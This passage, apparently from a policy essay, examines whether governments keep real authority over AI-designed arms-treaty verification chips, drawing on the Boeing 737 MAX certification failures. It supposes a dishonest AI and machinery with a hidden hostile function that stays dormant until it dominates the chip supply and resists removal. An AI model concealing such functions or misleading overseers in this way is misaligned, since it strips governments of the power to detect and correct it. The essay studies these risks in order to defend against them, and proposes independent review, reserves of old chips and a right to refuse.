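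Control over repairs also gives the designer power. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing realised that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and one of the FAA's representatives consented. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Under a treaty, several governments might have to sign each update, but that would only let them accept or reject what someone else had written. If only the AI could write a repair, they would have to choose between a known flaw and new code that nobody had examined.

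The designer also gains power as refusing becomes more disruptive. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months at great cost to Boeing, but airlines had other aircraft. A government that had scrapped its old chips would have to shut down most of its computing power to refuse the new ones.

Suppose that safe treaty machinery is worth a gain of 10 to a government, and machinery with a hostile hidden function would cause a loss of 100. Refusing causes a loss of *R*. If the government thinks the machinery is safe with probability *p*, accepting is better when

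10 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) > −*R*.

| Loss from refusing (*R*) | Confidence needed to accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 25 | 68% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 90 | 9% |

In the last row, the government would do better to keep the machinery even if it thought the machinery was ten times as likely to be hostile as safe, because it would have lost its alternatives. It would have learned nothing reassuring about the machinery itself. Once treaty chips made up a majority, they might also be able to resist removal.

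The fifth source of leverage arises when only one of the two governments has an honest AI. If the American AI is honest and the Chinese one is not, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, both governments can have the same vote and inspection rights, but only Washington will learn what it is agreeing to. Beijing would have little reason to believe a warning from Washington.

Having several regulators offers less protection if they all depend on the same source of information. Boeing's employees planned to give the European regulator the same account of MCAS that they gave the FAA. But after the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. They acted because the crashes were similar, without waiting for an explanation of the software. A government with a less trustworthy AI could protect itself similarly by agreeing in advance that certain events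 would make it switch the devices off, whatever the explanation.

### Is it dangerous to depend on what we do not understand?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI replaces them, their influence may shrink through a series of individually reasonable decisions. This could happen without anyone intending it or any single advance in AI causing it.

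Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions, none of which requires fully understanding how the AI works internally.

People can safely rely on experts and machines they don't understand if enough independent people check them, failures become public, and someone can stop using what has failed. Aviation is strong evidence for this. Hardly any passengers understand the aircraft they board, yet US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, over more than ten million flights a year.

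If Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials will keep signing approvals for treaty devices while fewer and fewer engineers can explain them. Reviews will get shorter, governments will reject fewer updates, and AI systems will explain more of the alarms. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will take years to install the devices, early failures will lead to stricter rules, and auditing the devices will become a human profession. Governments could track all of these changes from the start.

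The MAX case supports both predictions at different times. Boeing's share of the certification tasks rose from about a third to almost nine-tenths in around three years, without any single decision to hand over control. After the crashes, Congress and the FAA took some of that control back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A serious accident might interrupt it.

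But the FAA recovered because the crashes revealed the problem and left the agency's powers intact. Accidental flaws in treaty machinery might show up in the same way, but machinery with a deliberately hidden function might work perfectly until its designer had enough chips to make correction impossible. Aviation's safety record is good evidence that people can depend on complicated machines from designers who share their basic aims, but much weaker evidence about a designer that may be waiting for an opportunity.

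### What governments could do to keep real authority

The most direct remedy is to employ more independent engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA hire enough experienced specialists and let Boeing's representatives speak to them without fear of punishment. It also recommended that manufacturers have safety teams that are independent of the designers but able to influence the design. Independent engineers would need the power to delay approval as well as give advice, because FAA managers had overruled their own experts on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft.

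In Aghion and Tirole's model, hiring engineers raises *E*. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 would cut the AI's share of decisions by almost half, but hiring more engineers cannot achieve this if none of them can understand the design. Governments would get more from their engineers by rejecting designs that the engineers cannot explain, unless the AI supplies evidence that people can verify. Aghion and Tirole call such evidence "hard" information, as opposed to "soft" information, which the principal has to take on trust. A proof that a small, trusted program can check is a good example, as long as it proves the right statement.

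Governments could also keep a stock of old chips so that they could refuse the new ones. A reserve of about 10 per cent of a country's AI computing power, the share left running in Steven Veld's scenario, could probably keep essential services going. Hospitals and banks would have to practise running on it every year, because their newer software might otherwise stop working on the old chips. Each government would also be tempted to use its reserve to train forbidden systems, so both would have to guard and seal it together. The reserve would weaken the treaty slightly, but finding a fault in the new chips is of little use to governments that cannot do without them.

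Expiry dates can stop approval from continuing by default. A government might authorise a device for two years, after which it would stop working unless officials approved it again. This helps only if officials have time for a proper review. If a review takes a year and each approval lasts three months, they will renew approvals without reading much. They will do the same if letting the devices expire would shut down the economy, so expiry dates also require a reserve of old hardware.

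Staged adoption works well against accidental faults. If a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 device-months, a three-month trial of 1,000 devices has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Larger trials could find rarer faults. But a hidden function could stay inactive until half the chips had been replaced, so trials at 1, 5 and 20 per cent would not reveal it. Even if the trials succeed, the design check still needs to be finished while the new chips are a minority.

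Finally, each government needs a right to refuse machinery without first proving that something is wrong with it. An engineer who cannot explain part of a chip may have good reason to reject it but no evidence of a hidden function. But a government could also refuse in order to delay the treaty or win concessions. The treaty could limit this by letting a refusing government keep its old chips switched off, or under the monitoring both sides already accept, while the designers supply a simpler version.

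Governments would also have to use this right from time to time. They could commission two competing designs for each device, so that rejecting one would be routine. They could also switch the treaty machinery off for one day each year and check that they can still verify the agreement using guards, power meters and cut cables. If a government kept postponing this exercise, that would be a sign that it had become dependent on the machinery.
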